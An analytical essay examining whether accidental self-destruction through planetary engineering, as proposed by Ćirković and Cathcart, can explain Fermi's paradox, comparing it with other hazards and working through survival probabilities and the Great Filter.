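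A planet's star may matter as much as its age. Unterborn, Johnson and Panero (2015), in *Thorium Abundances in Solar Twins and Analogues*, measured thorium in 14 Sun-like stars and found levels from 59 to 251 per cent of the Sun's. Little of the difference was due to age. The ratio of thorium to silicon, a main ingredient of a rocky mantle, still varied by a factor of 2.6. Some young planets must therefore be richer in thorium than some old ones.

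Engineering an older planet would not necessarily be deadlier, even if older planets were more geologically active. The Earth's interior releases about 6 × 10¹² moles of carbon dioxide a year, which contains 72 million tonnes of carbon. Humanity emits that much from fossil fuels in about two and a half days. A planet twice as active would have more eruptions, and Ćirković and Cathcart do mention natural super-eruptions as part of their explanation, but a civilization killed by one would not have died from failed engineering. They give no mechanism by which extra activity would make a badly planned project worse.

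### Life under permanent cloud

The second reason is cultural. Ćirković and Cathcart argue that humans have always looked up, placing their gods on mountain tops and building their science on astronomy. A species living under unbroken cloud might look down instead. They take the idea from the mathematician Brian Davies, who imagined such a world in a 2002 essay and concluded that science would still develop there, but more slowly and somewhat differently.

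Stephen Webb had gone further and listed cloudy skies among his fifty explanations of the silence, arguing that people who never saw the stars might never develop the technology to communicate with us. Ćirković and Cathcart find that extreme. They imagine a technological civilization under such skies whose equivalent of NASA explores the planet's interior. It would be more likely to try something like the core probe, and it would never have seen Venus, our nearest example of what a greenhouse effect can do.

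This argument conflicts with their earlier claim that civilizations have accidents because they understand their planets poorly. A species that put its best minds and most of its money into the geosciences ought to understand its planet better than we do. Venus also isn't essential. Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide warms the Earth in 1896, and George Simpson found the first limit on how much heat a moist atmosphere can radiate in 1927, decades before anyone knew how hot Venus was. Seeing Venus certainly helped, since Goldblatt and Watson trace much of the later theory to planetary science, but a physicist who could never see past the clouds could have worked out the theory without it.

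If a species living under clouds put little effort into astronomy or spaceflight, we might never hear from it even if its planet remained safe. This would be a simpler explanation for its silence than an accident, and a stronger one the more the clouds turned its attention towards the ground.

Nobody knows how common these planets are. Ćirković and Cathcart suggest that they may fill whole regions of the Galaxy. They reason that cosmic rays, fast particles from exploding stars and other sources, might help clouds to form and are more concentrated in the spiral arms and the central bulge. The link between cosmic rays and clouds was controversial in 2003 and looks weaker now. In 2016 researchers on CERN's CLOUD experiment, which recreates the first stages of cloud formation, concluded that variations in cosmic rays do not appreciably affect today's climate through this process.

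Even a stronger effect would fall far short of making a planet overcast. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth, and supporters of the link between cosmic rays and clouds attributed changes of only a few per cent to it. Stars also drift in and out of the spiral arms, so a planet's sky would not stay overcast for its whole history. The astrophysicist Nir Shaviv, whose work Ćirković and Cathcart cite, used cosmic rays to explain ice ages, since extra low cloud reflects sunlight. If he was right, planets exposed to more cosmic rays would tend to be colder, and so harder to overheat.

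Ćirković and Cathcart proposed testing their idea by checking how many rocky planets around other stars are overcast. They hoped two European space missions, Darwin and Gaia, would help. The European Space Agency shelved Darwin in 2007. Gaia launched in 2013 to measure the positions of stars and could not examine a small planet's clouds.

The James Webb Space Telescope can study the atmospheres of a few rocky planets, mostly around red dwarfs, but astronomers have not yet used it to establish how cloudy any temperate one is. When a planet crosses its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular colours of starlight. High clouds can hide that pattern, so a cloudy planet can look like one with no atmosphere. In 2025 astronomers reported that TRAPPIST-1 d, a rocky planet about 40 light-years away, showed no sign of an Earth-like atmosphere. It could be bare rock, have very thin air or be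 covered by high cloud like Venus. This ambiguity makes the planets that Ćirković and Cathcart most need to count among the hardest to recognise.

### The trouble with borrowing from *Rare Earth*

Later work gives some support to the premise that civilizations live on geologically active planets. Unterborn and colleagues estimate that an Earth-sized planet without plate tectonics would stop releasing enough carbon dioxide to keep a temperate climate after about 1.8 billion years on average, and after 3.7 billion at the upper end of their range. They deliberately chose assumptions that shorten these times, but the Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilization, so a planet without plate tectonics might lose its temperate climate before a civilization could arise.

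Ćirković and Cathcart called the number of suitable planets "unimportant from our present point of view". That is true if the question is only whether a civilization could have such an accident. But Fermi's paradox depends on how many suitable planets there are, and Ward and Brownlee thought there were very few.

In the same paper that supports the idea of hotter early planets, Ward, Brownlee and Gonzalez also argue that a habitable planet must form from a cloud with at least half the Sun's share of heavy elements. That makes Earth-sized planets unlikely in the Galaxy's halo, its thick disk of old stars and the outer part of its thin disk. Ćirković and Cathcart need the geology without most of these restrictions, and they do not explain why they can keep only the geology.

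## How much silence self-destruction explains, and what it means for us

If civilizations are common and some of them ruin their planets by accident, how much of the silence this explains depends on how many do so, whether it happens before they settle other worlds, and whether anything visible outlasts them.

### Planetary engineering and its rivals

This table compares planetary engineering with other hazards that writers have blamed for the silence.

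| Hazard | Who would meet it | Would settling other worlds help? | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Species with nuclear weapons and rival powers | Yes, unless the war spread | Ruins, perhaps survivors |
| Engineered disease | Species that can redesign microbes | Yes, with quarantine | A planet full of other life |
| Nanotechnology | Species that build self-copying machines | Perhaps not, if the machines can travel | The machines |
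| Exhausted resources | Any species whose consumption keeps growing | Only for a while | Survivors, old probes, transmitters |
| Artificial intelligence | Any species that develops advanced computing | Probably | The AI itself |
| Planetary engineering | Species that try a fatal project | Yes | A hot planet that looks natural |

A disaster on one planet spares anyone living elsewhere, so timing matters. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, pointed out that a devastating war would have to come before a species spread across its planetary system, unless the war could destroy its sun. Ćirković and Cathcart accept a similar condition, since in their scenario humanity overdevelops macro-engineering before it colonises other planets. That could happen, but the dangerous period might be short. A civilization that can put sunshades in space is already partway to living there,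 although one that cools its planet with particles needs only aircraft.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that AI advances faster than spaceflight because it is largely a computing problem, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. If the same is true elsewhere, superintelligent AI arrives while a species still lives on one planet. Garrett suggests that civilizations then last only 100 to 200 years after they start using radio. With optimistic guesses about how often civilizations arise, the number communicating at any one time is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, which gives one or two in the whole Galaxy.

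An AI that killed its makers would still be there. Garrett concedes that machines would be especially well adapted to space travel, so his explanation works only if they die too, perhaps in a nuclear war that automated weapons escalate. Failed planetary engineering avoids this problem, because an overheated planet has no successor to send out probes. From a distance, the planet would look much like Venus, which overheated naturally. This fits the silence well, but astronomers would struggle to tell a failed project from a natural disaster.

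Resource exhaustion is the form of self-destruction most likely to affect every civilization. A planet has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a roughly constant rate, so no species can increase its consumption exponentially forever. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, conclude that a fast-growing civilization must either slow down or collapse. Those that slow down could survive without our having noticed them, because they may not have reached us yet.

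They would have to be very slow, though. Neighbouring stars are roughly five light years apart. A frontier that advanced by that distance every 90,000 years would cross the Galaxy in 1.8 billion years, the head start that Lineweaver's figures give the average Earth-like planet. A civilization that collapsed might also leave remains for us to detect. Haqq-Misra and Baum imagine "graveyard" civilizations whose automatic transmitters outlive them, and they note that we could easily have missed a probe 1 to 10 metres across in the asteroid belt.

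In his 2018 book *The Great Silence*, Ćirković also defines the paradox to include the absence of "traces" of other civilizations, as well as of their activities, in a passage quoted in *The Grass of the Universe* (2024). A species that dies early, on its home planet, has had little time to leave traces.

### The arithmetic of a partial solution

If a million civilizations arise in the Galaxy and each meets *k* independent hazards that each kill 90 per cent, then

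expected survivors = 1,000,000 × 0.1ᵏ

Five such hazards leave 10 survivors on average, and six leave one. Even then, complete silence is not the likeliest result. Each civilization has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so the chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

With only five hazards, the chance of silence is about 1 in 22,000. With seven, the average falls to 0.1 survivors and the chance of silence rises to about 90 per cent. Prantzos (2020) argues in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* that expected numbers below one should be read statistically.

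A weaker hazard makes far less difference. If planetary engineering kills 10 per cent of the civilizations that get that far, ten survivors become nine. If one survivor was expected without the hazard, the chance of silence rises from 37 to 41 per cent. It would take 22 hazards of this size to do as much as one that kills 90 per cent. So planetary engineering could have destroyed 100,000 of the original million civilizations, if it struck first, and still explain very little of the silence.

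Self-destruction can explain much less of the silence if a civilization's chances of surviving different hazards are not independent. If one civilization in a thousand is careful enough to avoid every hazard, 1,000 out of a million survive, however many hazards there are.

Whether 1,000 survivors would be too many depends on what they do. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) finds, using a simple model, that our failure to detect radio signals makes more than about a thousand communicating civilizations unlikely. By that standard, three hazards that each destroy 90 per cent of civilizations would nearly be enough to explain the radio silence. Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?* that a single civilization that wanted to expand could fill the Galaxy, so the absence of visitors is much harder to explain.

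There may also be less silence to explain than Ćirković thinks. In his review of *The Great Silence*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) objects that Ćirković assumes without justification that some ancient civilizations would by now dominate the Galaxy's energy use and that we would have noticed. Wright thinks that structures enclosing stars may be impractical, and that astronomers have hardly begun to search even for radio signals.

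### Why 5,000 years?

Some researchers work in the opposite direction, from the silence to how long civilizations last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use a version of the Drake equation, a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the 1960s for the number of civilizations we might detect:

*N* = *N*ₚ × *f* × *L* / *T*

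Here *N* is the number of civilizations that exist at the same time, *N*ₚ the number of habitable Earth-like planets, *f* the share of them that ever produce a technological civilization, *L* the average lifetime of a civilization, and *T* the time for which a planet can support life. Rahvar and Rouhani assume that there are a million such planets, that each can support life for 5 billion years, and that each produces exactly one civilization. The equation then becomes *N* = *L* / 5,000. If we are the only civilization now, *N* is at most 1 and *L* at most 5,000 years.

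Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a forecast. They consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, and the limit would be 50,000 years at the low end of that range and 500 years at the high end. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilization, the limit for a million planets would be 5 million years. They also accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years fit the silence, because two civilizations could exist at the same time without lasting long enough to find each other. They estimate that the search would take around 200,000 years with ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.

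The limit also applies only to the average. If 999,999 civilizations died almost immediately and the last one survived for 5 billion years, the average lifetime would still be 5,000 years. That one survivor could have settled the Galaxy many times over. A short average lifetime therefore doesn't resolve the paradox unless there are almost no exceptions. We also can't tell from the average why civilizations die, although Rahvar and Rouhani mention "tampering with the climatic system" alongside war, overuse of resources and disease.

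### Ćirković's own objection

In his 2009 review, Ćirković writes that "the same qualms about exclusivity apply" to geo-engineering and other newer means of self-destruction as to nuclear war.

The objection comes from a principle that the astronomer and novelist David Brin proposed in 1983. Other things being equal, we should prefer explanations of the silence that need few independent local causes. Ćirković calls these non-exclusive. An exclusive explanation needs the same thing to happen separately on planet after planet. A nuclear war in one civilization, for example, would not explain why the others are silent. Civilizations many light years apart share no governments, engineers or safety rules, so an accident on one planet makes an accident on another no more likely.

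A single cause that affects every planet avoids this difficulty. If one event had a 90 per cent chance of wiping out all one million civilizations together, the chance of silence would be 90 per cent. If each civilization instead faced a separate 90 per cent risk of destroying itself, about 100,000 would survive.

Ćirković therefore prefers gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars. A burst in our Galaxy could cause mass extinctions over a large part of it. James Annis suggested in 1999 that bursts had repeatedly set back evolution on many planets at once, so the older planets would have lost much of their head start. If bursts have become rarer as the Galaxy has aged, many civilizations may be emerging only now. Ćirković likes this explanation partly because it offers hope of finding others without implying a bleak future for us. But he admits that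 some planets could escape the bursts by chance, and that nobody has found an explanation that clearly meets Brin's standard and all his other requirements.

Ćirković and Cathcart wrote in 2004 that blaming any single cause would be naive, and they allowed for a mixture of causes that included civilizations deliberately leaving us alone. This partly answers the objection, which hardly affects their modest claim but does count against the more ambitious one about total silence. Adding more local hazards raises the death rate, but it also increases the number of independent causes, which Brin wanted to keep small.

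A better defence is that distant civilizations may follow the same technological path. Physics is the same everywhere, so different species could discover the same dangerous technology without any contact. According to Bostrom, a technology could silence the Galaxy only if virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations discovered it and the discovery led almost universally to existential disaster.

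Planetary engineering might meet the condition about discovery, but it probably fails the one about disaster. Ćirković and Cathcart expect "a wide spectrum of possible outcomes", only some of them catastrophic. Bostrom thinks asteroid impacts and super-eruptions are unlikely to explain the silence because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Some would also be lucky with their engineering.

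Ćirković kept self-destruction in his later work. Damien Broderick's 2019 review of *The Great Silence* lists the book's 36 explanations, which Ćirković grades from A to F. "Self-Destruction, Advanced Version" (number 22) is one of ten catastrophic explanations, listed separately from nuclear war (21) and exhausted resources (24). The 2009 review made a similar division, with one entry for nuclear war and another for newer technologies, including geo-engineering. The highest grade in the book, an A-minus, goes to the idea that only a few Earth-like planets develop the feedbacks between life and environment that keep them habitable. Ćirković therefore rates every form of self-destruction below an explanation in which civilizations are rare to begin with.

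### The warning for Earth

Ćirković and Cathcart also wanted to warn people about this danger. They draw on Bostrom and on the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had just appeared, to claim that the usual methods of risk analysis do not work for existential risks and that human-made existential risks greatly outweigh natural ones.

Ćirković and Cathcart don't spell out the reasoning behind the claim about methods, but it is easy to supply. Insurers estimate the frequency of fires from past fires, and engineers improve bridges after one collapses. But there is no record of human extinctions to study, and nobody would survive the first to learn from it. Experts can still analyze some of these dangers by checking their physical mechanisms. For example, they don't need a history of failed core probes to calculate how little carbon one could release.

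Our history gives some support to the claim about human-made risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been only about 5 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. New technologies have no such record. But our record of survival may be misleading, because a species wiped out by a natural disaster leaves no one to study its history. Ćirković acknowledged in 2009 that natural hazards may be more frequent than the Earth's past suggests. Even if human-made risks are greater overall, planetary engineering may not be among the worst.

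Ćirković and Cathcart also criticize how governments and companies assess large projects. They quote *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who found that environmental assessments often work through checklists of well-known local effects and ignore global, systemic or long-term ones. This is probably the paper's most practical point, but it applies more to projects with a local purpose, such as damming a gulf, than to solar geoengineering, where the global effect is the purpose and researchers study it closely.

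### When the silence is bad news

The usual way of connecting the silence with our own future comes from Hanson, who listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilization that spreads through the universe. They include the origin of life, complex cells, tool use and our present stage. Since nobody seems to have completed them all, at least one must be extremely improbable, a barrier Hanson called the Great Filter. We may already have been lucky if the improbable steps are in our past, but if most of the filter lies ahead, we should expect to fail as nearly everyone else has.

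Hanson counts about a billion trillion stars in the visible universe, so his filter has to be far stronger than one that only explains the silence of our Galaxy. If every star had produced a civilization at our stage and only one civilization in a million avoided destroying itself, a million billion would still survive. Hanson therefore thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. But in his illustrative solution, we have only about a 1 per cent chance of neither destroying ourselves soon nor permanently banning colonisation.

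The silence cannot show by itself where the filter is. Take three possibilities and, purely for illustration, give them equal odds:

- civilizations are very rare
- they are common, but nearly all destroy themselves
- they are common, and many survive and spread

The silence rules out the last, so the probability of widespread self-destruction rises from a third to a half. The silence can't raise it further, because a Galaxy where civilizations never arose would be just as quiet as one where they all died. Only other evidence can, which is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life began there independently, it probably begins easily, and the filter is more likely to be ahead of us. Suppose such a discovery were ten times as likely if civilizations are common as if they are rare. Making it would then raise the probability of widespread self-destruction from 50 to 91 per cent.

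If life or intelligence is rare, as the full *Rare Earth* theory implies, we can infer almost nothing from the silence about our chances of survival. Bostrom notes that improbable steps could lie both behind and ahead of us, so a species that was very lucky to evolve might still be very likely to destroy itself.

Even if the silence is a warning, we can't tell which danger it warns of, because war, disease, AI and planetary engineering would all leave the Galaxy quiet. Haqq-Misra and Baum are rightly cautious about their own explanation, saying that the silence makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that humanity must move to sustainable development. The silence should likewise make us at most slightly more worried about planetary engineering, which probably explains little of it.

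Ćirković and Cathcart use the danger of planetary engineering to explain the silence, so they would be arguing in a circle if they also used the silence to prove the danger. They need separate evidence that some project would be fatal, and the core probe does not provide it. They make a reasonable case that a civilization could, in principle, destroy itself in peacetime with a well-meant project whose global effects nobody had checked. They do not establish how likely that is, or that powerful technologies in general tend to lead to self-destruction.

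Ćirković has since worked on the wider problem of identifying dangerous technologies before anyone builds them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he responds to Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which holds that technological development under conditions like today's is likely to devastate civilization. He proposes a map of possible technologies, or "tech tree", that would show where the dangerous ones lie. It would be hard to mark dangers that nobody has yet recognised, which by the reasoning of the 2004 paper are the ones civilizations fail to avoid.
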